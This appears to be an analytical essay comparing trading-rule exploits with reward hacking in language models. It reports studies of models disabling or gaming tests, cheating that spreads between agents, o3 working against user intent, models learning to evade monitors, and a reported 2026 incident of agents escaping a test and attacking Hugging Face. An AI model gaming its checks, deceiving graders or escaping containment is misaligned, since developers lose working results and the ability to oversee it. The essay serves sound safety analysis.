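Training may also teach a model reward-seeking in general, rather than just a particular shortcut. Reward-seeking is OpenAI's term for acting on what the model believes its grader rewards, whatever its designers intended. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grader favoured. As training progressed, o3 increasingly did what the grader favoured. A model like this wouldn't need to find each new loophole by trial and error, because it would already be looking for whatever the grader accepts.

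### Spread between tasks and between agents

Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned in the arithmetic game carried over to standard programming benchmarks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between less similar tasks in a model trained specifically to exploit rewards. Training it to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Ordinary training might produce less transfer, because developers don't usually train models to exploit rewards.

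Agents can also learn a cheat from each other without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see each other's submissions. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated.

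The effect outlasted the original task. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. Automated Trading Desk learned from the SOES bandits in a similar way. Because agents can learn a trick from others, a thousand of them using it may represent only one discovery.

Something similar happened outside these experiments in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had already been exploiting an internal software system for two months, and OpenAI continued training after discovering this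 and fixing the flaws. Rogero infers that the training reinforced the search for exploits. That is plausible, but without a comparison group, the incident can't show how much the training contributed.

### What reduces cheating

Clearer instructions greatly reduce cheating in some models. On short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent by telling it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the larger software projects, similar wording reduced the rate only from 66 to 54 percent. In Kouremetis's study, stricter prompts lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under them. Some cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

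METR had less success discouraging o3 from cheating. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs, both with and without an instruction not to cheat. When told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95 percent. With just 20 runs for each prompt, the increase could easily be chance, but there was clearly no large improvement.

When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory software tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero. This doesn't show that the agents had become more honest, because an agent can hardly produce the wrong answer a test requires without seeing the test. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

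Developers can also change what training teaches. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a method of asking the model to cheat during training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the visible test but failed the others. The model later cheated less on ordinary prompts if its training prompts had asked for such programs. It probably learned to cheat when asked rather than whenever it could. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the content of the request matters. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that nobody understands very well why it works.

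METR warns that a model penalised when a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The same weakness probably affected Byrd's attempt to train a program not to spoof. METR would prefer developers to use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring code and then repair it.

### What the models had already read

Language models are trained on text that almost certainly includes court opinions about spoofing and articles about Hide Not Slide. A language model that spoofs in a simulated market may be repeating a strategy from that text. If so, the behaviour belongs at step 1 on the provenance scale, however original it looks. Byrd's six-move trading program made a smaller discovery, but it wasn't trained on accounts of spoofers such as Michael Coscia.

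In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without showing how to do it. The models later reward hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Khalifa and colleagues' experiment shows that examples can also influence the choice of trick. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had seen o4-mini's cheats almost always disabled the test, one of the methods o4-mini had used. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone never did that. It changed the target instead. For example, if it could make 23 but not 24, it set the target to 23. The models differed in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. But there is better evidence that the smaller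 model found its own exploit, since nobody had shown it one in the experiment.

For years, programmers have discussed the general trick of fooling a test. But o3's code for retrieving METR's answer depended on the details of METR's scoring program, so o3 probably had to work out those details itself. Similarly, Coscia didn't invent spoofing, but he found his own way of doing it.

A researcher can show that a model has found a new gap only if the training data doesn't describe it. The smart-contract agents met this standard by finding two new flaws, but the rules they read were code, and they could confirm an exploit on a copy of the blockchain.

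Tax codes and exchange rulebooks offer no such check. Liu and colleagues trained models in simulated institutions, but a gap in a simulation may not exist in real law. If a model proposed a new tax loophole, a court or tax authority would have to confirm that it worked. It would also be hard to show that the loophole was new, since tax advisers and trading firms keep their best ideas secret.

Reading the rules may not be enough to find unintended strategies either. Direct Edge's approved rules misdescribed its order types, so a language model with only the rulebook would have been misled. A model that could also send test orders might have caught the error. Asking a current model about the same rules would prove little, because it has probably read Bodek's story.

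### How closely an agent resembles a quant

A language-model agent is much more like a quant than the CoastRunners program was. It can read a rule, guess where its author made a mistake, and test the guess. It can also reason about what would happen in a particular case before trying it, as Bodek did when he drew orders on a napkin.

A model in training can make far more attempts than a quant can. Khalifa and colleagues' models went through 4,000 problems five times, making several attempts at each, and training could reinforce a cheat that worked even once. Each failure used only a little computing time, whereas a quant who experiments on an exchange loses money on every mistake, and others there may notice. When training reinforces a cheat, every copy of the model inherits it, while a quant has to explain the idea to a colleague.

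Penalties also work differently for models, which have no careers to lose. Coscia went to prison, and a trader can lose a job on suspicion alone. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and gives them a financial incentive to score well, yet it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. People may have had less need to cheat that way, since they could use simpler methods such as starting the clock late, which METR has occasionally seen. Kouremetis's strictest prompt warned that cheating meant automatic failure, but eight of the 22 models still produced successes by cheating. The threatened penalty had no consequence beyond the test.

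A language model, like a quant, can identify what a rule's author intended. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to retrieve the precomputed answer matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times, though on some other tasks it consistently judged its shortcuts acceptable. A quant who exploits an exchange's rules is usually doing what the trading firm wants, whereas o3 was working against the people who gave it the task.

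## How far do the exploits bear on trained AI systems?

The argument from high-frequency trading to trained AI systems combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- The gap claim: detailed rules leave gaps that somebody can profit from.
- The search claim: strong rewards lead capable searchers to those gaps.
- The training claim: training by itself produces systems that find such gaps and use them, although nobody asked them to.

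Someone can accept the gap and search claims and still doubt the training claim. Most of the documented trading exploits would give that person no reason to reconsider.

### Rules with gaps, and people who look for them

The claim that even experts design rules with gaps is already well supported. Traders profited from Nasdaq's system for small orders, Direct Edge's treatment of hidden orders and the timing of CME's trade reports, and the people who designed these systems knew markets well. The cases don't show how common such gaps are, because nobody publishes a list of the rules that traders studied and failed to exploit.

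Some mistakes in a rule can't be exploited. In the Belfer Center essay, Schneier describes a typing error in the American tax law of 2017 that classed military death benefits as earned income, so that some bereaved families received unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. He calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody can use it to pay less tax. He contrasts it with a corporate scheme that combined Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to shift profits to places with little or no tax. The scheme exploited the way several countries' laws interacted, so proofreading one of them wouldn't have revealed the problem. A training reward can likewise contain errors that the system has no way of using to raise its score.

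Some gaps are also deliberate. Schneier writes that lobbyists who insert a favourable clause into a tax law are hacking the legislative process, not the law itself. Trading Firm A did something similar when it asked Direct Edge for an order that kept its time stamp. A model in training usually can't ask anyone for a different reward. Hide Not Slide, the best-documented case, is therefore weaker evidence about gaps in training rewards than an exploit that traders found in existing rules.

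The search claim also has good support, provided the searchers are people. But a strong incentive often wasn't enough. Bodek lost money for most of a year without identifying the cause, and Automated Trading Desk's price forecaster didn't detect the gap in Nasdaq's system. In both cases, another person supplied the answer. We also don't know how many firms searched hard and found nothing, since failed searches don't lead to court cases.

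The evidence that AI systems can search capably for exploits comes from outside trading. For example, AI agents instructed to look for flaws in smart contracts found two that were previously unknown. Schneier distinguishes an AI told to find loopholes from one that exploits a loophole inadvertently while pursuing another goal. He considers inadvertent exploitation more dangerous because people might never notice it. The claim about training concerns this inadvertent kind, and nobody has documented a case of it at a trading firm.

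### How much one exploit should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far the news of an exploit should raise someone's confidence in the training claim:

new odds = old odds × (rate of such exploits if the claim is true ÷ rate if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, on average, people in some industry find 9 exploits a decade whether or not the training claim is true, while programs find 3 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

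| What one knows about the exploit | Rate if the claim is true | Rate if it is false | Likelihood ratio | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who found it | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 55 percent |
| A person found it | 9 | 9 | 1 | 50 percent |
| A program found it | 3 | 1 | 3 | 75 percent |

An exploit of unknown origin supports the claim with a likelihood ratio of only 12 to 10, because most exploits would have turned up even if the claim were false. Someone who heard about Hide Not Slide without knowing its history might reasonably move from 50 to 55 percent confidence in the claim. If they then learned that people at Trading Firm A had specified the order type, they should return to 50 percent.

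The rate of 9 for people is open to question. If some rules are full of gaps, both people and programs will find more of them, so an exploit found by a person is slight evidence that programs would find some too. But it is evidence about programs only because it suggests that market rules have gaps. Once a handful of cases have established this, another case found by a person adds very little.

Secrecy weakens the evidence further. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an exploit found by a program is only one-twentieth as likely to become public as one found by a person. The public would then hear of 9.15 exploits a decade if the training claim is true and 9.05 if it is false. If nobody knows whether a person or a program found a newly reported exploit, the report favours the claim by about 1.01 to 1, which is too little to matter.

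The lack of any documented exploit found by a program is only weak evidence against the claim, because few exploits become public. If every exploit became public and exploits turned up independently of each other, a decade without one found by a program would have a probability of 5 percent if the claim is true and 37 percent if it is false. That would be evidence of about 7 to 1 against the claim. With the one-in-twenty chance of publicity, the probabilities become 86 and 95 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1. The evidence is weaker still for the years before 2022, when most trading programs seem to have been unable to invent a way of trading at all.

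It would also be a mistake to count every firm that used an exploit as separate evidence. Once one firm knows the trick, others will copy it or hear about it from the exchange whether or not the training claim is true, so each later firm has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Treating ten firms that used one order type as ten independent exploits of unknown provenance would give a ratio of 1.2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 6 to 1. Assuming that programs found all ten would raise it to 59,049 to 1.

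Different exploits of the same rule are not fully independent either. Hide Not Slide was a response to a single regulation, and other venues apparently offered similar order types. Together, these order types may show only that one regulation was unusually easy to exploit. Ten exploits of unrelated rules would be much better evidence.

A discovery by a program doesn't always justify the likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Spoofing was so profitable in Byrd's simulation that almost any working optimizer would have chosen it. That result was nearly certain whether or not the training claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The result from Mizuta's genetic algorithm is better evidence because the setup made it less inevitable, though it comes from a single run.

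### Whose objective does the exploit defeat?

A trading firm that exploits an order type gets the profit it wants by gaming rules that an exchange or a regulator wrote, and other traders bear the cost. But when a language model passes a coding test by disabling it, the model is gaming an objective that its own trainer set, and the developer doesn't get working code.

Reward hacking may be easier to correct than the trading exploits were, once a developer notices it. The developer usually wants it to end, can inspect the model's attempts, and can rewrite the reward. An exchange can't look inside a trading firm, and the firm has an incentive to keep a profitable exploit secret.

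The closest equivalent to reward hacking in finance takes place inside a firm. Suppose a bank pays a trader a tenth of each year's profit and claims nothing back after a loss. The trader sells insurance against a market crash, which earns $1 million in nine years out of ten and loses $20 million in the other. Over a typical decade, the trader collects $900,000 in bonuses while the bank loses $11 million before paying them. The trader does well on the bank's measure of success while defeating its purpose. Badly designed bonuses are a better financial precedent for reward hacking than Hide Not Slide. A program that exploits a flaw in its firm's backtest is another close match.

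A defender of the inference can reply that both kinds of exploit rely on actions that the written rule permits or rewards but its author would have ruled out. Liu and colleagues' comparison of regulations with reward functions relies on this similarity, which is real. Skill at finding such actions under an exchange's rules should help in finding them under a scoring program.

That reply is good enough for the gap claim and the search claim, which don't depend on who loses. It only partly supports the training claim. It explains why a trained system might be able to game its trainer's objective, but a quant who makes money for an employer is no evidence that a trained system will act against the people who trained it.

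Some AI systems do resemble the trading firm, in that whoever runs them profits at other people's expense. The program in the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues would make money for its owner by moving the price, and other traders would bear the loss. The same is true of Byrd's spoofing program. Pricing programs that keep prices high benefit their owners at the customers' expense. An agent that was told to drain a real smart contract, and did so, would take money from the contract's users and give it to whoever was running the agent.

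*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns about AI agents in markets using a case of this type, Shearer and Rauterberg's benchmark experiment. Its account of the experiment omits the outside holdings that gave the program an incentive to manipulate the benchmark. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman, which found that spoofers could adapt to evade improving detectors, but that their spoofing became less effective as they adapted. Outside enforcement can thus reduce the damage even when a program's owner does not want to stop the manipulation.

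Schneier imagines a version of the Volkswagen scandal in which an AI designed the engine software that cheated on emissions tests. The programmers would be satisfied, he writes, and the accountants ecstatic. Nobody inside the company would have much reason to investigate. The trading cases are a useful warning about how long a profitable exploit can stay hidden when an AI system exploits outsiders on its owner's behalf.

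An exploit that earns its owner a profit may still defeat the owner's objective. Suppose a firm rewards a program for trading profit, and the program earns $1 million by spoofing. If this exposes the firm to an expected fine of $3 million, the program has gamed the firm's objective as well as the exchange's rules, because the reward left out the fine. If the expected fine is $100,000 and the managers care only about money, the same behavior games only the rules. Tsaknaki and colleagues similarly connect their result to misspecified rewards, pointing out that a program trained to maximize trading profit may learn to manipulate prices even when nobody wants that.

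### The market as the optimizer

One can accept that people thought of the exploits and still argue that the optimizer is the trading firm, or the market that weeds out unprofitable firms, and that the employees are only its parts. On this view, it matters no more which employee thought of an exploit than which weight in a neural network made the CoastRunners agent circle the lagoon.

The economist Armen Alchian made the classic argument for looking at markets this way. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he set out to explain economic behaviour without assuming that firms maximize profit, which they can't reliably do when they don't know the future. He treated the economy as a mechanism that keeps firms that make a profit and discards those that make losses, whatever reasoning led to those results.

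The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) introduces the idea with an example of drivers who leave Chicago by different roads, only one of which has petrol stations. After a day, every car still moving will be on that road, even if all the drivers chose at random. An observer who knew where the petrol stations were could predict this without knowing anything about the drivers. Manne and Zywicki (2014) explain in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* that, for the same reason, economists can model the surviving firms as if they had been maximizing profit.

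Training resembles this kind of selection because a reward strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why the model tried it. Alchian allows that a firm may not know the criterion that decides whether it survives, and the CoastRunners program had no information about what its score was meant to measure. If selection by profit can produce exploits without anyone's foresight, selection by reward might too.

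This explains convincingly which strategies last, but much less convincingly where they come from, because selection can only keep what somebody has already tried. Athenarium's *Uncertainty and the guide to action* quotes Alchian's view that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary", and Alchian immediately adds that he isn't arguing that they are absent. His theory also allows for firms that imitate successful rivals.

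A rough calculation suggests that unprofitable firms failed too slowly for their failure alone to have spread the trading exploits. Suppose that one firm in a hundred uses an exploit, that 10 percent of firms with it and 20 percent of firms without it fail each year, and that new firms use it at the same rate as the survivors. The odds that a firm has the exploit then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each year, so it takes about 39 years for half the firms to have it. Even if half of the firms without it failed every year, it would take about eight years.

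Those failure rates are invented, but Hide Not Slide spread far faster than either version of the calculation allows, because people told each other about it. By Bodek's account, Direct Edge's sales director recommended it to him only about a year after Trading Firm A first asked for it.

Firms can copy individual ideas from each other through gossip, but when a firm goes bankrupt, its good ideas disappear with it. Automated Trading Desk learned its Nasdaq exploit from other traders. If nobody had talked, the firm might have gone out of business before discovering the exploit.

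Hiring can have the same effect, because a quant who moves to a competitor can bring a strategy and an explanation of why it works. Training is partly similar, since models learn from text and from other models' answers, including cheats, as in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

The exchanges' sales and technical staff passed ideas along, and their conversations with customers also influenced which order types the exchanges built. Without such conversations, Direct Edge might never have built Hide Not Slide, and selection among trading firms could not have found an order type that did not exist. In an ordinary training run, nobody offers the model a more favorable scoring rule.

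Legal advice, by contrast, can filter out strategies because of their purpose. If a lawyer warns a firm that a strategy looks like spoofing, the firm may drop it before it earns any profit. Firms that take such advice will therefore use fewer exploits than they would if they selected strategies for profit alone. AI training includes a comparable filter only if developers add one, such as a monitor that penalises suspicious attempts.

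Some exploits depended on none of these channels. Larsen and Veiby learned theirs from the market itself, and Coscia said he did too. Treating the market as the optimizer leaves out almost everything of interest about Hide Not Slide, but it leaves out less about exploits like these, because blind trial and error might have found them too.

The comparison also fits language models better than it fits the CoastRunners program. A market selects among strategies proposed by people who can read rules and explain tricks to each other. When developers train a language model, the reward selects among attempts by a system that can also read rules and has learned from many human explanations. A trading firm is a reasonable analogy for this whole process, and it suggests that a reward will preserve an exploit once the model has tried one. The analogy doesn't show how often a model will try one, and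 most of Khalifa and colleagues' models never learned to cheat from the reward alone.

Goldstein also argues that findings about human behaviour in markets may not hold where autonomous algorithms do the trading, because there is little evidence that reinforcement learning captures human cognition at a high level. If he is right, evidence about human traders is a poor guide to trading programs and should be an even poorer guide to programs that do other things. The objection is weaker for language models, because they learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning begins.

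### Who draws the parallel, and in which direction?

Schneier reasons from trading and other human institutions to future AI. In the Belfer Center essay, he says financial systems are probably the first place to look for AI-generated exploits, because their rules are designed to be "algorithmically tractable". He imagines giving an AI the world's financial data, laws and news, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He argues that ambiguous rules should offer some protection in the near term because they are hard to translate into code.

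Part of this forecast has held up well. Agents found new flaws in smart contracts, which are financial systems whose rules are already code. Ambiguity now protects rules written in ordinary prose less than it did, since a language model can read them. It still gives some protection, because a model that proposes a new loophole in a tax law can't confirm that a court would accept it.

Schneier's argument depends little on the high-frequency trading example. He states that hacking has so far been an exclusively human activity, which is hard to reconcile with his account of recommendation engines that learned to promote extreme content without anyone planning it. His other examples of machines finding exploits come from AI experiments and, unlike high-frequency trading, bear directly on the claim about training. A simulated footballer kicked the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to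 throw it back in and leave the goal undefended. A programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not triggering its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan, of the University of Michigan, also reason from trading to AI in general. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who introduce the pair's 2017 article on autonomous trading agents in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, write that Wellman and Rajan hope this one area will yield broader conclusions about how to regulate autonomous agents and keep AI under control. This different use of the parallel treats trading as a place to try out laws and enforcement on increasingly independent programs. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much who found the exploits of 2009.

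The editors caution that Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system for granted, and that anyone who applies their conclusions elsewhere would have to examine the ethical framework behind them. The editors also note that people in finance have a strong incentive to deal with badly behaved trading agents because the losses could be large. A developer whose system harms only outsiders might not have that incentive.

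Wellman did not assume that programs were already discovering manipulation. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, described four levels of behaviour for a program that looks for arbitrage:

1. It searches passively for price differences that already exist.
2. It tries to widen them by moving the market, for example by spoofing.
3. It tries to create new ones, for example by inventing financial instruments.
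4. It maliciously subverts the market.

At the time, Wellman listed whether a program could learn manipulation strategies automatically as an open question. Later simulations have shown that one can in artificial markets, subject to the reservations above about how much the designers supplied. Wellman also told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, that he and his colleagues didn't know how far firms had automated manipulation. He hoped that experience with near-term trading agents would offer lessons for the arrival of superintelligence.

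Kumar's own leading example doesn't show whether optimizers find exploits. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software that mistakenly activated a testing program in the live market. The program sent millions of bad orders and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. The case shows how quickly a program can do damage, but this one wasn't searching for anything and the firm didn't profit.

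Wellman suggested building public programs that would search for arbitrage without trading, as an early warning of what firms' AI systems might be finding. Such programs could also supply the evidence that court files lack. If one found an unintended way to profit from an exchange's rules, its logs would show that a machine had found it. Each such case would justify a ratio closer to 3 to 1.

The AFM reasons in the opposite direction, from AI experiments to markets. It warns in its 2026 report that building integrity constraints into a trading program's objective may not fully prevent manipulation. Its example is the boat race, which it describes as a Google DeepMind experiment in training a program to win by finishing as fast as possible.

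Both details are wrong. OpenAI published the experiment in December 2016 and described CoastRunners as one of the games it had been training programs on. Google DeepMind retold the story in 2020 and credited Amodei and Clark, so the AFM may have mistaken the retelling for the original. The mistake about the objective matters more. People intended the program to finish quickly, but its reward came from hitting targets. If it had been rewarded for finishing quickly, driving in circles would have been a failure, not specification gaming.

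The AFM's warning still holds despite these mistakes, because many other experiments show programs gaming their rewards. Its direction of argument is also the safer one when the subject is programs that learn which orders to place, because it starts from evidence about learning programs. The AFM still has to show that a real market would give such a program enough feedback to learn from.

The AFM took the evidence for its warning from AI research, so the warning is not independent support from finance for a claim about AI. Citing both the boat race and the AFM would count the same experiment twice.

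The AFM also wants firms to document how they retrain their models, when they change a model's objective and when people intervene. It proposes this so that firms can prove their safeguards still work after retraining. The same records could help an investigator tell whether a program learned a manipulative strategy or a person wrote it.
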